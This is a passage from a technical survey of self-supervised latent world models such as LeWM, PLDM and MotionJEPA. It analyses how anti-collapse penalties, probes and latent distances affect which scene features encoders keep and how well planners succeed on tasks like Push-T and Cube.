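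They tested this on the moving dot and on real videos of a swinging pendulum, using a different contrastive method for the pendulum. With unrelated frames from other episodes, fixed noise pushed the probes' errors towards those of random guessing in both cases. With frames from the same episode, the errors stayed close to those of encoders trained directly on the true positions. In a two-dimensional embedding of the pendulum, fixed noise had split the ring of angles into a separate cluster for each video, and using frames from the same episode restored the ring.

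Gulati and Nemenman also varied how quickly the noise changed. With comparisons across episodes, the error rose steadily as the noise slowed. This fits the earlier inference that a contrastive encoder gives more weight to features that stay correlated across the time gap. With comparisons within an episode, the error was largest when the noise stayed correlated for about the length of the episode, because such noise still helps tell frames apart. Longer episodes reduced this error but didn't help the original method.

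An encoder trained only on comparisons within episodes gets no training signal to record anything that stays constant in them. Losing these features is harmless if the goal photograph shows the same scene, but not if the agent has to recognise which room it is in. The method also needs episodes that cover much of the system's range, and it can push apart the representations of identical states when a motion repeats.

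Gulati and Nemenman did not train any agents, but the contrastive reinforcement learners described earlier might have the same weakness if the scenery changed between episodes, because they draw their unrelated states from across their experience.

### When a fast feature survives

How much a feature changes from one step to the next depends on the length of the step. Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs so that each predicted in steps twice as long as the one below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels lost the pose of the robot's legs but kept its position. The effect was clear only where the fastest feature changed at least twice as fast as the slowest. The speeds were closer together in the manipulation data, where little disappeared. Slowness alone is therefore a weak reason to expect the block's angle to disappear before its position in Push-T with its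 plain background.

A feature can also survive because it helps to predict others. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a JEPA selects features as a set. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values at time $t$ of the features in a set $S$. Among the sets that the embedding can hold, an ideally trained encoder represents one that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the information that the set's present values give about its next values. If every feature evolves independently, this amounts to keeping the most predictable ones.

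To test the other case, they trained encoders on images that combined two photographs with a light that turned red or green at random. A probe could read the light's colour better when the light more reliably determined which photograph would change next, even though the light's next colour remained unpredictable. In another experiment, strengthening the link between two photographs weakened the representation of an unrelated pair. The embeddings had only three dimensions, so these results show the direction of the effect but not its size in a world model. They suggest that adding a predictable object to a scene could displace a goal-relevant object from the representation, even if the goal-relevant object behaves exactly as before.

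### Pong, Dino and Golf

LeWM's embedding has 192 dimensions. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM on three simple games whose states can be described with only six to eight numbers, excluding velocities.

- In **Pong**, the actions move two bats, a ball bounces between them, and a scoreboard changes when a player scores.
- In **Dino**, a dinosaur jumps over a cactus in front of drifting clouds. The sky's colour stays fixed, and a row of hearts counts its remaining lives.
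- In **Golf**, the actions move a ball past sliding bars and a rotating cross, on a wooden background that stays fixed within each episode.

Each encoder was trained on 10 million four-frame episodes, and probes were then fitted to its frozen embeddings. The errors below are divided by the variance of the feature, so an error of 1 is as bad as always guessing the average. "Tuned" means that the penalty's weight was chosen by search, and "pooled" means that the penalty treats time differently. The inverse-dynamics model trains its encoder by recovering the action from two successive embeddings.

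| Feature | Untrained | LeWM | LeWM, tuned | LeWM, pooled and tuned | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.012 | 1.001 | 0.005 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.650 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| Dino: clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 0.059 | 0.498 | 1.075 | 0.037 |
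| Dino: dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Dino: hearts | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.787 | 0.006 |
| Dino: sky | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Golf: bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.317 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| Golf: cross | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.059 | 0.986 | 0.083 |
| Golf: ball | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Golf: wood | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.377 | 1.003 | 0.033 |

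With its default settings, LeWM kept the scoreboard in Pong and lost the ball and the bats. An illustration in the paper shows it keeping the bats too, but the probe errors, averaged over three runs, don't support that. In Golf, LeWM kept only the wood. The inverse-dynamics model kept whatever the actions move directly and lost most of the rest.

The disappearance of the bats is the most informative case, because unpredictability can't explain it. Their next position follows from their present position and the action, so a perfect predictor would make no error on them. In Dino, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1. The encoder had represented the dinosaur and then dropped it, but this didn't show in the training loss.

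### Changing the penalty

The tuned columns weaken the case that LeWM's penalty itself is at fault. In Pong, raising the penalty's weight from 0.09 to 100 restored the bats and most of the information about the ball. The two scores may not easily fill 192 directions evenly, so a heavy penalty could favor encoding anything else that varies.

LeWM normally applies the penalty to one time step at a time, across different episodes, so repeated copies of an embedding from one episode never enter the same calculation. Pooling all the frames puts these copies together, which makes the batch look less Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if an encoder records only the background, pooling $T$ frames per episode makes the expected penalty $T$ times what it would be for a properly spread batch.

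Pooling and tuning together recovered every feature in Pong, but left large errors for the cactus and the clouds in Dino and for most features in Golf. Applying the penalty only along time, with its weight tuned, recovered the cactus and the dinosaur in Dino, with errors of 0.005 and 0.003, but lost the sky, the hearts and the clouds. This version lost every feature in Golf. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, a stronger penalty delayed the collapse onto the background but did not prevent it.

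Some of the failure in Pong comes from LeWM's default settings, while the evidence for a deeper limitation comes from Dino and Golf. The tuning would also be hard to copy in practice, because Karmann and colleagues chose each weight by how well probes recovered the true state, which a designer may not know, and because the best weight for ordinary LeWM was 100 in Pong but 0.1 in Golf.

### Learning from difference images

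MotionJEPA keeps the Gaussian penalty (SIGReg) and adds a prediction task. It subtracts each frame from the next, pixel by pixel, so anything that stayed still cancels out. A second encoder turns this difference image into a vector $d_t$, and a small network has to predict $d_t$ from the frame embeddings $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. The network can succeed only if those embeddings contain information about what moved. SIGReg also acts on $d_t$, to prevent complete collapse in the second encoder.

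The method needs no action labels, and it uses the extra networks only during training. With the same settings for all three games, Karmann and colleagues brought every probe error below 0.1.

### Planning in front of a changing background

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, gave each Cube episode its own photograph as a distant background and changed nothing else. LeWM's planning success fell from 74% to 52%, and a probe's average error for the cube's position rose from 1.3 to 10.5 centimetres, well over the 4 centimetres the task allows.

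Contrasting frames from the same episode raised the success rate to only 56%. Chen and colleagues reached 78% by also estimating how each pixel moved and treating frames with similar motion as partly related. This remedy relies on the background staying still.

Karmann and colleagues put a wooden texture behind all four of LeWM's test tasks, using a different section of the texture for each episode. The table gives the planner's success rates for goals 25 steps away.

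| Training | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 43.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| LeWM, pooled | 55.2% | 14.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0% | 83.6% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 99.6% |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 80.8% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 100.0% |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, LeWM had reached 90% on Push-T with plain backgrounds and longer training. The smaller drop on Cube fits the earlier observation that even random actions often meet that task's threshold. For goals 50 steps away, MotionJEPA averaged 70.3% over the four tasks, compared with 11.8% for LeWM, but reached only 28.0% on Push-T.

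The comparison is somewhat unfair to LeWM, which used its default penalty weight even though a much larger one had fixed its failure in Pong. The pooled version used a weight chosen on the games. Static information also helped the planner. When Karmann and colleagues removed the penalty that favours slow features in the ordinary embeddings, MotionJEPA's average for the nearer goals fell from 81.8% to 65.4%.

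Slow features such as the background can also cause failures after training. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that world models that encode only slow features fail in new environments where those features differ, even if the dynamics are the same.

### What a probe can show

Most of the evidence that a feature has disappeared comes from probes, and whether a probe fails depends partly on its design. A linear probe of MotionJEPA's embeddings has an error of 0.416 for the cactus, while Karmann and colleagues' deeper probe has an error of 0.011. The embeddings therefore contain the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't recover well. An error near 1 from the deeper probe is much stronger evidence of loss, though some other function might still recover the feature.

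Probes can read much of Pong's state even from an untrained network, so a low error is not necessarily a result of training. For this reason, Karmann and colleagues count a feature as kept only if its error is at most 0.1. A probe can also infer one feature from another, such as a bat's position from the ball's. The researchers reduced this risk by drawing the starting states and actions at random, but it remains in ordinary robot recordings, where a gripper is often next to the object it moves.

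Each probe tests one feature in one kind of embedding. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports that position probes do well whether or not velocity can be recovered from the embeddings. Planners compare the goal with predicted embeddings, which can contain less information than encoded ones. MotionJEPA's error for the cactus rose from 0.011 to 0.243 after five predicted steps.

A probe does not measure how a feature affects the latent distance or the planner's choices. In Push-T with the wooden background, probes recovered the block's angle with average errors of about 24 degrees for pooled LeWM, 24 for inverse dynamics and 23 for MotionJEPA, but the planners succeeded in 14%, 84% and 78% of trials, respectively. Errors for the agent's position differed far more, at 56 for pooled LeWM and less than 10 for the other two, so the angle probably does not explain pooled LeWM's lower success rate.

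## What variance, covariance and Gaussian penalties guarantee

LeWM's embeddings lost the ball and the bats in Pong even though a penalty against collapse was active throughout training. Such penalties depend only on the statistics of the embeddings, so they can keep every direction in use without ensuring that the embeddings encode the ball, the bats or any other particular content of the image.

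### VICReg's variance and covariance terms

VICReg, one of the two methods in the moving-dot experiments, was designed for pairs of distorted copies of an image. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add two penalties to the matching loss and compute both over a batch of embeddings with $d$ coordinates:

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

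The variance term $v$ is zero when every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1, and the covariance term $c$ is zero when no two coordinates are correlated. The embedding $(x, y, x+y)$ shows why both terms are necessary. Its variances are 1, 1 and 2, so $v = 0$, but the third coordinate has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, so $c = 4/3$.

The variance term uses the standard deviation because a penalty on the variance itself would barely push a coordinate's values apart near complete collapse. The values are then almost equal, so moving one of them hardly changes their variance. The standard deviation keeps a steady slope until the variance falls to about $\epsilon$, which Bardes and colleagues set to 0.0001.

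If both terms are zero, $C$ is diagonal with entries of about 1 or more, so its eigenvalues are also about 1 or more and it has full rank. A small but non-zero penalty does not guarantee full rank. Suppose 192 coordinates each have variance 1 and always add up to zero. They then have no variance in one direction, yet any two have a correlation of only $-1/191$, and $c$ is about 0.005. In a batch of 128 embeddings, chance correlations between 192 independent coordinates bring $c$ to about 1.5. The empty direction still raises the penalty slightly when averaged over many batches, but it can't be detected from a single batch.

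### Barlow Twins' cross-correlation loss

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, combine matching and decorrelation in one matrix. Let $R_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between coordinate $i$ of the first copy's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the second copy's. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1-R_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}R_{ij}^2,$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. A diagonal entry reaches 1 only if the coordinate varies and the two copies agree on it, up to a shift and a change of scale. At zero loss, $R$ is the ordinary correlation matrix of the embeddings and equals the identity, so again the rank is full. But correlations ignore scale, so the loss doesn't determine how much each coordinate contributes to a latent distance.

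A linear classifier on an encoder trained with both terms classified 71.4% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy fell to 57.3% with only the diagonal term, which allows coordinates to repeat one another. With only the off-diagonal term, it was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

### SIGReg's random projections

Two coordinates can be uncorrelated even though one determines the other. If $x$ is a standard Gaussian, $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ has variance 1 and no correlation with $x$, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero for this pair. SIGReg is stricter because its target is a whole distribution, a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

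Comparing distributions in 192 dimensions directly is impractical, so SIGReg compares them along random lines. It draws $M$ random unit vectors $u$ and projects every embedding onto each of them, which gives $M$ lists of ordinary numbers $h_n = u^\top z_n$. For each list it computes

$$T = \int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{ith_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt,$$

where $w$ is a weighting function, and the penalty is the average of $T$ over the lists. The sum inside is the *characteristic function* of the projected batch, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is that of a standard Gaussian. If every embedding is the same, the sum has size 1 at every $t$, whereas the target has already fallen to 0.14 at $t = 2$. A coordinate that is always $+1$ or $-1$ would satisfy VICReg's variance term, but its characteristic function is $\cos t$, which is $-0.42$ at $t = 2$. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution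 that matches the Gaussian along every line is that Gaussian. An exact match therefore makes the coordinates independent as well as uncorrelated.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) introduced SIGReg and argued for its target, a Gaussian with equal variances. They compare two embeddings that contain the same features and have the same total variance, one with equal covariance eigenvalues and one with unequal eigenvalues. With the unequal embedding, there is always some task on which a regularised linear probe has a larger bias, and an unregularised probe's coefficients vary more between training sets. For two kinds of nonlinear probe, they prove that the Gaussian with equal variances is the unique optimum. These results concern how best to arrange a fixed set of features, and don't address which features the encoder should record. They also apply to probes trained on labels, not to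 distances to a goal.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the argument covers only the worst case over all tasks. They also show that the matching loss pulls embeddings away from the Gaussian target, because it favours shorter embeddings for images whose distorted copies have different embeddings. When they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length and direction, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 78.9% to 81.0%. Adding a penalty that made length and direction independent, as they are in an isotropic Gaussian, halved the gain.

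### How many lost directions a batch can hide

The Cramér–Wold theorem applies to the full distribution, but training uses batches. LeWM applies SIGReg to 128 embeddings at a time, and 128 vectors can't span 192 dimensions. A low SIGReg value on one batch therefore can't show that the embeddings have full rank.

Das and Chaudhari measured how much dimensional collapse SIGReg fails to detect. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to a subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them within it to minimize the SIGReg penalty. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions then passed SIGReg's test, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

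Suppose the embeddings have equal variance in $r$ of $d$ directions and none in the rest, with a total variance of $d$. Along a random line their variance is 1 on average, but it differs from line to line, and these differences have variance

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

In a batch of $N$ embeddings from a true Gaussian, the measured variance along a line also fluctuates because of sampling, with a variance of about $2/N$. Collapse is detectable only if the variation it causes across lines clearly exceeds this sampling variation. When the embeddings fill 48 of 64 directions, the variation from collapse is 0.010. The sampling variation is 0.008 with 256 embeddings but only 0.002 with 1,024, and SIGReg rejected the batches at the larger size. Neither quantity depends on the number of random lines, so using more lines doesn't help.

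For LeWM's 128 embeddings and 192 directions, the two numbers are equal at $r \approx 76$. Over many batches, SIGReg still pushes towards equal variance because its expected value is higher for collapsed embeddings, but this push may be weak compared with the prediction loss. Das and Chaudhari found signs of this in an image encoder trained with SIGReg. They measured the participation ratio, $(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, which is related to effective rank and equals the number of directions when all eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are equal. It rose from 22.6 out of 64 after 40 epochs to 40.0 after 200.

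### Every penalty satisfied, and no block

As the moving-dot experiments illustrated, an encoder can bring all of VICReg's losses to zero by copying a fixed background. The same encoder satisfies the other two penalties, even if they work perfectly. Let $b_1, \dots, b_d$ be features of the background that stay fixed within an episode, and suppose that across episodes they are independent standard Gaussians, unrelated to the block. Take the encoder

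$$e(o) = (b_1, \dots, b_d).$$

Two frames from the same episode have the same embedding, so the cross-correlation matrix between their embeddings is the identity and the Barlow Twins loss is zero. The embeddings also follow SIGReg's target distribution exactly, so the SIGReg penalty is no higher than for a true Gaussian sample.

The embeddings have full rank $d$ across episodes, but moving or turning the block never changes the embedding. If the goal photograph shows the same scene, its latent distance from every state in the episode is zero, so a planner or reinforcement learner would face complete collapse within the episode.

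Even with a plain background, an encoder can nearly satisfy all these penalties using only one coordinate of the agent's position. Let $u$ be that coordinate, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the encoder output $\sqrt2\cos(k\pi u)$ for $k = 1, \dots, 192$. These waves have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so VICReg's penalties are zero. If the action determines where the agent goes next, the prediction error can be zero too. The embeddings lie on a curve, so they don't satisfy SIGReg exactly, but a random projection of them is a randomly weighted sum of 192 waves, and its values are close to Gaussian. The embeddings use all 192 directions but contain only the information about the block that can be inferred from $u$.

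### Weak signals and absent ones

*Whitening* is the direct way to give every direction the same variance. It replaces $z$ with

$$\tilde z = C^{-1/2}(z-\bar z),$$

which divides the embedding by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. This is the rescaling that restored the weakly encoded angle in the example of the block at the wrong angle. It amplifies any noise in that direction by the same factor, so if the noise is as large as the angle signal, half of the new variance is noise.

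When the encoder multiplies the angle by zero, the eigenvalue is zero and the inverse doesn't exist. Adding a small constant to $C$ makes the formula computable, but the result along that direction is still zero.

A penalty during training has more scope, because the encoder still receives the image and could start to record the angle. The variance term gives it little reason to. Consider one coordinate of a linear encoder, $z = \sum_f w_f x_f$, where the input features $x_f$ are independent with variances $\sigma_f^2$. If $S$ is the coordinate's standard deviation, then

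$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial w_f} = \frac{\sigma_f^2\, w_f}{S}.$$

The variance term does not change a weight of zero, and it makes other weights grow at a rate proportional to the feature's variance in the input. Turning a small block changes few pixels, so the variance term would mainly strengthen whatever else the coordinate already encodes. The covariance term can then decorrelate other coordinates from that stronger feature, and they may come to encode the block's angle or another function of the same strong feature, as in the encoder made of waves. This may be how a heavier penalty restored information about the bats in Pong.

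### PLDM and LeWM

PLDM, a 2025 world model from Sobal and colleagues, brings VICReg's penalties to planning. It trains its encoder and predictor together from images, as LeWM does, but its loss has seven terms. In the form that Maes and colleagues used as a baseline, five of them are active:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 18\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + 12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time-sim}} + 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}}.$$

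The variance and covariance terms come from VICReg and are computed across episodes at each time step. The fourth term pulls successive embeddings together. The last term applies the variance penalty along time, within a single episode. It rules out the background encoder above, which would incur almost the full 0.7 penalty because its embedding never changes during an episode. It doesn't rule out encoding the agent alone, since the agent moves. The two inactive terms are a covariance penalty along time and an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the embeddings so that the action can be predicted from them. Maes and colleagues list a weight of zero for both after a search over 256 settings on Push-T, so the comparison doesn't test PLDM with the inverse-dynamics loss.

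LeWM's two-term loss replaces all these extra terms with SIGReg alone, weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$. On Push-T, LeWM succeeded in 96% of trials and PLDM in 78%, averaged over three training runs each. LeWM was also easier to tune. Its success stayed above 80% for every $\lambda$ tested from 0.01 to 0.2 and dropped sharply only at 0.5. The number of random projections hardly mattered, as Das and Chaudhari's analysis would suggest.

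The 18-point lead is weaker evidence for the Gaussian penalty because other parts of LeWM had effects of similar size on Push-T. Without dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the predictor's internal values during training, LeWM fell to 78%, the same as PLDM. A smaller predictor gave 81% and a larger one 87%. When Maes and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy method with Adam, an optimiser that follows the gradient of the cost, LeWM reached 84% and PLDM 80%.

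Zhao and colleagues later retrained LeWM with six random seeds. The table lists their results beside the PLDM and DINO-WM rates, which they took from Maes and colleagues. DINO-WM needs no penalty against collapse because its encoder is frozen.

| World model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| DINO-WM, images only | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
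| LeWM, trained again | 84% | 83% | 85% | 67% |

In this run, LeWM leads PLDM by 7 points on Push-T. LeWM does worst relative to the other methods on Two-Room, even though the state in that environment is only the position of a dot.

### Two numbers in 192 directions

Maes and colleagues suggest that Two-Room is too simple for the penalty, because an encoder can hardly turn the dot's two coordinates into a Gaussian with equal variance in 192 directions. LeWM still kept the dot's position, since linear probes recovered it from both LeWM and PLDM with a correlation of 0.996. If the penalty does harm here, it must do so by changing how the embeddings are arranged.

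A dot on a track shows how that could happen. Its position $u$ runs from 0 to 1, the goal is at 0.25, and the encoder outputs the waves $\sqrt2\cos(k\pi u)$ from the earlier example. These waves are the smoothest functions of $u$ that have equal variance and no correlation. The table gives the squared latent distance to the goal for embeddings with 2 and 192 coordinates.

| Position of the dot | 2 coordinates | 192 coordinates |
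|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 392 |
| 0.45 | 2.4 | 381 |
| 0.65 | 3.4 | 387 |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 382 |

With two coordinates, the embedding distance to the goal grows as the dot moves away, but with 192 it is nearly the same everywhere and is largest at the position closest to the goal. A planner could not use this distance to choose which way to move. The fastest wave goes up and down 96 times along the track, so even a tiny step changes the embedding drastically. In a square room, the smoothest 192 functions vary much more slowly, with at most about 15 half-waves from wall to wall, but the distance would still level off roughly a tenth of the room's width from the goal.

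Trained encoders don't reach this extreme, because their variances are unequal. PLDM's 97% also needs explaining, because its penalties favour full rank too. One difference is that VICReg's variance term sets a minimum but no maximum, while SIGReg also penalises variances above 1. An encoder can satisfy VICReg's term with a variance of 100 in the slowest waves and 1 in the rest, and the slow waves then dominate the distance.

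The most direct test is to change the embedding's width and keep the penalty. In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM at several widths and tested it on 200 episodes that shared nothing with the training data. On Two-Room, success fell steadily as the embedding grew, from 95% with 32 dimensions to 92% with 96 and 88% with 192. A larger encoder with 384 dimensions reached 83%. This supports the explanation for Two-Room, but not a general rule that narrower is better, because success on Push-T was higher with 192 dimensions (93%) than with 96 (89%). Maes and colleagues had also found that success on Push-T dropped when the width fell below about 184.

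### Gaussian penalties on subspaces

Sub-JEPA, Zhao and colleagues' looser version of the penalty, uses $K$ fixed random matrices, each with perpendicular rows of unit length. Each matrix maps the 192 numbers to a list of $192/K$ numbers, or six when $K = 32$, and SIGReg acts on each list separately.

Applying SIGReg to each six-number list instead of the whole embedding weakens the guarantee considerably. On the whole embedding, SIGReg reaches its minimum only if all 192 directions vary. On the separate lists, it can reach its minimum when the embedding varies in as few as six directions, because it doesn't constrain how the lists relate to each other. The encoder can then concentrate its variance in fewer directions, which should suit a two-dimensional state.

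The best $K$ depends on the task. Two-Room and Cube did best with 32 lists. On Push-T, success was 89% with 16 lists, 28% with 32 and 9% with 64. Zhao and colleagues suggest that very short lists give unreliable estimates of whether the embeddings are Gaussian. The lower minimum rank may also contribute, since Push-T's state takes six numbers if the block's angle is written as a sine and a cosine. But a robot arm and a cube need at least as many numbers, so counting dimensions doesn't explain why the shorter lists worked for Cube.

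The choice of projections also matters. When Zhao and colleagues used random matrices without perpendicular rows, success on Two-Room fell to 53%, well below ordinary LeWM. Success was 62% when they trained the matrices along with the encoder, perhaps because the matrices drifted towards directions in which the penalty was already low.

### Embeddings of variable length

Achituve and colleagues propose Adaptive LeWorldModel, which keeps the wide embedding but plans with only its first few coordinates. During training, a small extra network sets a length $k$ for each sequence. The predictor receives the first $k$ coordinates, with zeros in place of the rest, and must predict the whole next embedding. Early coordinates are available most often, so training tends to put the most useful information there. Ordinary SIGReg would penalise the zeros, so the method changes the SIGReg target to a mixture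 in which the first $k$ coordinates are Gaussian and the others are zero.

At test time, the extra network uses the first image and the goal image to pick $k$, and the planner measures distance over only those $k$ coordinates. The table compares this method with LeWM at full width and at the best width for each task, all with encoders of the same size.

| Task | LeWM, 192 numbers | LeWM, best width | Adaptive | Average $k$ |
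|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 88% | 95% | 100% | 8 |
| Reacher | 84% | 85% | 86% | 49 |
| Push-T | 93% | 93% | 96% | 53 |
| Cube | 69% | 72% | 79% | 16 |

The adaptive method's gains aren't due only to the shorter distance, since LeWM did worse on every task even at its best width. When ordinary SIGReg replaced the mixture, the adaptive method lost 8 points on Cube and chose 128 coordinates on average.

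Achituve and colleagues tested the effect of the ordering on two simulated oscillators, whose known state consists of two positions and two velocities. They recorded the oscillators through ten mixed and partly noisy measurements. A linear probe recovered 98% of the variance of the state from a four-dimensional LeWM embedding, but only 90% from an eight-dimensional one. It also recovered 98% from the first four coordinates of an eight-dimensional adaptive embedding.

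This ordering could create a new way for a planner to miss information about the goal, because the first coordinates hold whatever best predicts the next embedding, which may not be what the task requires. If a block's angle were stored in coordinate 60, a planner that used only the first 53 coordinates would ignore it, although a probe on the full embedding would find it. There is no sign of this in Achituve and colleagues' success rates on the four standard tasks.

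### What the penalties restore in practice

In planners trained from images, the penalties let an encoder be learned without complete collapse and keep many directions of the representation in use. Whether goal-relevant features can be recovered from the representation depends on what else the images contain. Maes and colleagues' probes let us compare features within the same models. The table gives the correlation between each feature's true value and a nonlinear probe's estimate.

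| Feature | PLDM | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Cube: cube's rotation about the vertical | 0.106 | 0.164 | 0.304 |
| Cube: gripper's rotation about the vertical | 0.117 | 0.213 | 0.917 |

With Push-T's plain background, both penalties left the block's angle easy to recover. In Cube, neither preserved the rotation of the cube or the gripper. The loss of the cube's rotation may not be a failure of the penalties, because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn and little of its rotation can be recovered even from DINO-WM's embeddings. The gripper's rotation is visible in the images, since a probe could recover it from DINO-WM's much larger embeddings, but LeWM and PLDM lost most of it even with their penalties active.

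The success rates on Cube don't reflect this loss because the task checks only where the cube ends up. If a task also specified the gripper's rotation, raising the representation's rank wouldn't necessarily recover that information, since any other feature could supply the extra variance.

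## Features that can be decoded but barely affect the distance

On Push-T, a probe recovers the block's angle from LeWM's embeddings almost perfectly, but the latent distance that the planner uses may hardly depend on that angle. The evidence comes from planners, but a reinforcement learner rewarded by latent distance would depend on the same geometry.

### Metric leverage

Hu and colleagues measure how much a direction of the embedding counts by its *metric leverage*, which is its average contribution to the squared latent distance between two embeddings drawn independently. As noted earlier, this is twice the variance along that direction. To see why, let $c$ and $c'$ be the coordinates of the two embeddings along the $j$-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix, measured from the mean. Both have mean zero and variance $\lambda_j$, so

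$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-c')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] + \mathbb{E}[c'^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[c'] = 2\lambda_j.$$

Direction $j$'s share is therefore $\lambda_j/\sum_k\lambda_k$. A probe can make up for a small share by rescaling the direction, as in the example of the block at the wrong angle, but the latent distance uses every direction at its existing scale.

Suppose six independent variables describe the state, and each fills one of LeWM's 192 directions. The other 186 directions hold unrelated content, and every direction has variance 1, which is SIGReg's target. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen scenes is then 384, and the state contributes 12 of that, about 3%. Two scenes with identical states would still have an average squared distance of 372, or 97% as much. Unrelated content that stays fixed during an episode, such as the background, cancels out when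 comparing scenes from that episode, but content that changes with the robot's actions can easily contribute more to the distance than the state does.

### Perfect decoding with uncorrelated distances

Hu and colleagues prove that a linear decoder can recover the state exactly even though latent and state distances are almost uncorrelated. Their construction generalises the example above. Of $d_z$ independent Gaussian directions, $d_q$ hold the state with standard deviation $\alpha$, and the rest have standard deviation 1. A decoder recovers the state by dividing by $\alpha$. The squared latent distance is

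$$A + \alpha^2 B,$$

where $B$ is the squared distance between the two states, in standardised units, and $A$ comes from the unrelated directions. For Gaussians, $A$ has variance $8(d_z-d_q)$ and $B$ has variance $8d_q$. Since $A$ and $B$ are independent, the correlation between the latent and state distances is

$$\rho = \Big(1 + \frac{d_z-d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

It tends to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks, while the decoder remains exact. The table gives values for six state variables in 192 directions. (The proof uses $\alpha<1$, but the formula holds for larger values too.)

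| $\alpha$ | State's share of the average squared distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 11.4% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 22.5% | 0.85 |

The embedding has full rank in every row. In the last row, the correlation is high even though unrelated directions supply most of the distance, because the amount those directions add equally to every distance does not affect the correlation.

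The mismatch between decoding and distance disappears if the embedding is no larger than the state. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves this for a world whose variables are independent standard Gaussians, all equally predictable from one moment to the next. In that case, the encoder that best satisfies the matching loss and the Gaussian target outputs a rotation or reflection of the state, which preserves every distance. LeWM's embedding has 192 numbers, far more than Push-T's state needs, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

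Even at matching sizes, the units matter. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, consider an invertible linear encoder whose embeddings have the same variance $s$ in every direction. If the states $x$ in the training data have covariance $\Sigma$, the squared latent distance to a goal state $g$ is

$$s\,(x-g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-g).$$

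For uncorrelated features, equalizing the variance divides each squared error by that feature's variance in the training data. Suppose the block seldom turns in the recordings, so its angle has variance 0.04 and its position has variance 1. An angle error of 0.2 then adds as much to the squared distance as a position error of 1. Equal variance can therefore make a feature count too much as well as too little. This distortion does no harm if the planner can reach the goal exactly, but otherwise it leads to the wrong compromise. When Kang and colleagues let LeWM's target variances differ by up to a factor of two, planning success rose by 1 to 6 percentage points on all four standard tasks.

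### Calibrating the distance with SCALE

Hu and colleagues tested trained models by comparing the squared latent distance between pairs of held-out frames with the squared distance between their true states. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both distances put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On Push-T, the correlation was 0.13 for LeWM and 0.70 for DINO-WM. Yet a linear probe on LeWM's embeddings explained 92% of the variance in the state variables, compared with 87% for DINO-WM's.

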